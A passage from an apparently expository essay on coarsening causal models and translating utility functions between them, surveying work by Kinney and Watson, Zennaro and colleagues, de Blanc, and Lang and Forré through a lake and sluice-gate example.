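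The loss also changes smoothly with the probabilities. If state 3 occurred once in a thousand observations, setting it aside would restore the distinction between clear and murky at a loss of 0.001. Separating three or more states of A at once is harder. If the remaining states can be placed in any group, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

### Coarsening guided by utility

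One can use the utility function to decide what to merge, instead of repairing a shared model. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) proposes this as an alternative to the method of Chalupka and colleagues, which uses only probabilities. In the paper's example, Marlboro smokers die before 50 with probability 2.6 percent and smokers of other brands with probability 2.4 percent, so the older method keeps the brands separate. But it merges death before 50 with death after 90, because each smoking habit makes the two equally likely.

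Under Kinney and Watson's rules, two effects merge only if they have the same utility whatever the cause. Two causes merge if both give the highest possible expected utility, or if neither does. In the example, not smoking has an expected utility of 1,947, smoking Marlboros 1,772 and smoking other brands 1,729. The two kinds of smoking therefore merge, and early and late death stay separate.

The rule for effects keeps the lake's clear, murky and frozen states apart, which the shared model fails to do. The rule for causes groups the sluice settings into {a, b} and {c, d}, since a and b have the highest expected value. A planner then gets 6.2, compared with 5.6 from the shared model.

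This grouping cross-cuts the shared grouping of {a, b, c} and {d}. It omits that d freezes the lake three times as often as c, so no single prediction about ice holds for the block {c, d}. If settings a and b stopped working, someone using only this grouping would have no reason to prefer d to c, although d is worth 0.9 points more. B's users couldn't follow the grouping because it separates b from c, which B merges.

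Kinney and Watson assume a single known utility function. They consider the objection that this trivialises discovery, since the method may reveal only what the agent already cared about. They reply that scientific discovery is always directed at some goal. This defence is reasonable for one agent, but two agents with different goals could arrive at cross-cutting models by this method and face the original problem again.

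They also prove that, for almost all probability distributions, one can first group causes by observed expected utility and then run experiments only on the groups. But unless the utility function forces a tie, almost no distribution gives two causes exactly the same observed expected utility, so there is usually nothing to group. When two causes do tie, their effects can still differ, as with the two images in the third section.

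*Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that repeatedly choose among actions and learn from the rewards, using models at two levels of detail. It proves that the best action in the detailed model need not correspond to the best one in the coarse model, even if the abstraction is exact. This can happen with the sluice gate, where the shared model gives exact probabilities but ranks d above the block that contains a and b.

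A coarse model can change which action is better even if it preserves the order of the rewards. Suppose the detailed model has rewards 0, 1 and 10, and the coarse model renumbers them 0, 1 and 2. An action that always gives the middle reward is worse than a 20 percent chance of the top reward in the detailed model, but better in the coarse one.

Zennaro and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the best action to stay best. The abstraction's consistency error plus its "reward discrepancy", which measures how far the abstraction moves the distribution of rewards, must be at most half the gap between the best action and the next best. For the sluice gate, half the gap is 0.3 points. The consistency error is zero, but replacing the values of clear and murky water with 5 gives a reward discrepancy of about 4.3.

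*Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) uses the coarse model only to narrow the search and the detailed model to make the final choice. It proves that, in the coarse model, the value of the truly best action is below the highest value by at most twice the sum of the two errors, so the agent can discard any action that falls further below. For the lake that margin is 8.6 points, so the agent could discard nothing. An abstraction that merges only outcomes of similar value would help more.

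### Carrying values into another model

A planner who uses B's full model with A's expected values is translating a utility function from one set of concepts to another. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to do this for an agent that replaces its model of the world. The agent's utility function is defined over states of the old model, which may have no clear counterparts in the new one.

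De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states under that distribution. For the lake, A is the old model and B is the new one. The map that matches the fine states sends low to clear, high to murky, and medium to each with probability one half. The resulting values are 10, 5, 0 and 6, the same ones B's planner used.

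De Blanc instead finds φ without any fine states. The method searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the starting state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The method chooses the two maps that minimize the total difference between such predictions, including similar ones about sensor readings, and the model's own.

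In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five. The best map found in ten runs of a simple search sends each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divides the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. The right end keeps its utility of 1, and all other positions get 0.

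This goal would also survive in a shared coarsening. If one draws an edge wherever the map gives a substantial probability, the components are the left end, the middle positions and the right end, and the goal is constant on each. The methods would differ for a goal of standing in the third of the four old positions. The map gives the new middle position a value of about 0.5 and the fourth position a value of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. Under a shared coarsening, the agent's goal would be only to stand somewhere in the middle.

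De Blanc's method therefore gives every new state a value, whereas a shared coarsening can only average over a component. But the method assumes that both models have finitely many states and use the same sensors and actions. It would need changes to work for A and B, because A's users look at the water while B's users measure nutrients. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models.

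The method can also fail to identify what the agent values. If swapping two states of the old model changes none of its predictions, then swapping them in φ leaves the total error unchanged. Suppose an agent values an original painting but not a perfect copy, and its sensors can't distinguish the two. The method then can't determine which of the new model's paintings is the one the agent values. Avoiding this requires information from outside the two models about which states correspond.

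Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use a richer model instead of a shared coarser one. They want to infer people's values from their feedback on an AI system's behaviour, even when people misjudge what the system did. They assume that a person values behaviour according to a weighted sum of features, and that the feedback reflects the features the person believes are present. Since nobody can list a person's features exactly, they look for a model that "covers" the person's own, meaning that it can represent every value function the person might have and the feedback each would produce. It is enough that a linear map can translate the model's features into the person's, both for behaviour and for beliefs about it.

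A covering model keeps all of the person's distinctions, but it can leave more values undetermined. For the lake, the common refinement of A and B covers A. It has five states: clear with low nutrients, clear with medium, murky with medium, murky with high, and ice. Ratings for fine states 1, 4 and 5 determine all the values in A, since they include a clear, a murky and a frozen state, but they leave the refinement's two medium-nutrient states without a value. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the person's own. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the covering model, one can recover the person's values without knowing their model.

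In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and overlooks the only security vulnerability among them. The ratings then contain no information about how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, so a value function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as one that penalizes them. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator notices the vulnerability, resolves the ambiguity.

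Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they leave testing this to future work. The common refinement of causal models A and B can also be causally inconsistent even when both models are consistent, as in the xor example. A planner may therefore have to add more detail to the refinement before using it to predict the effects of actions.
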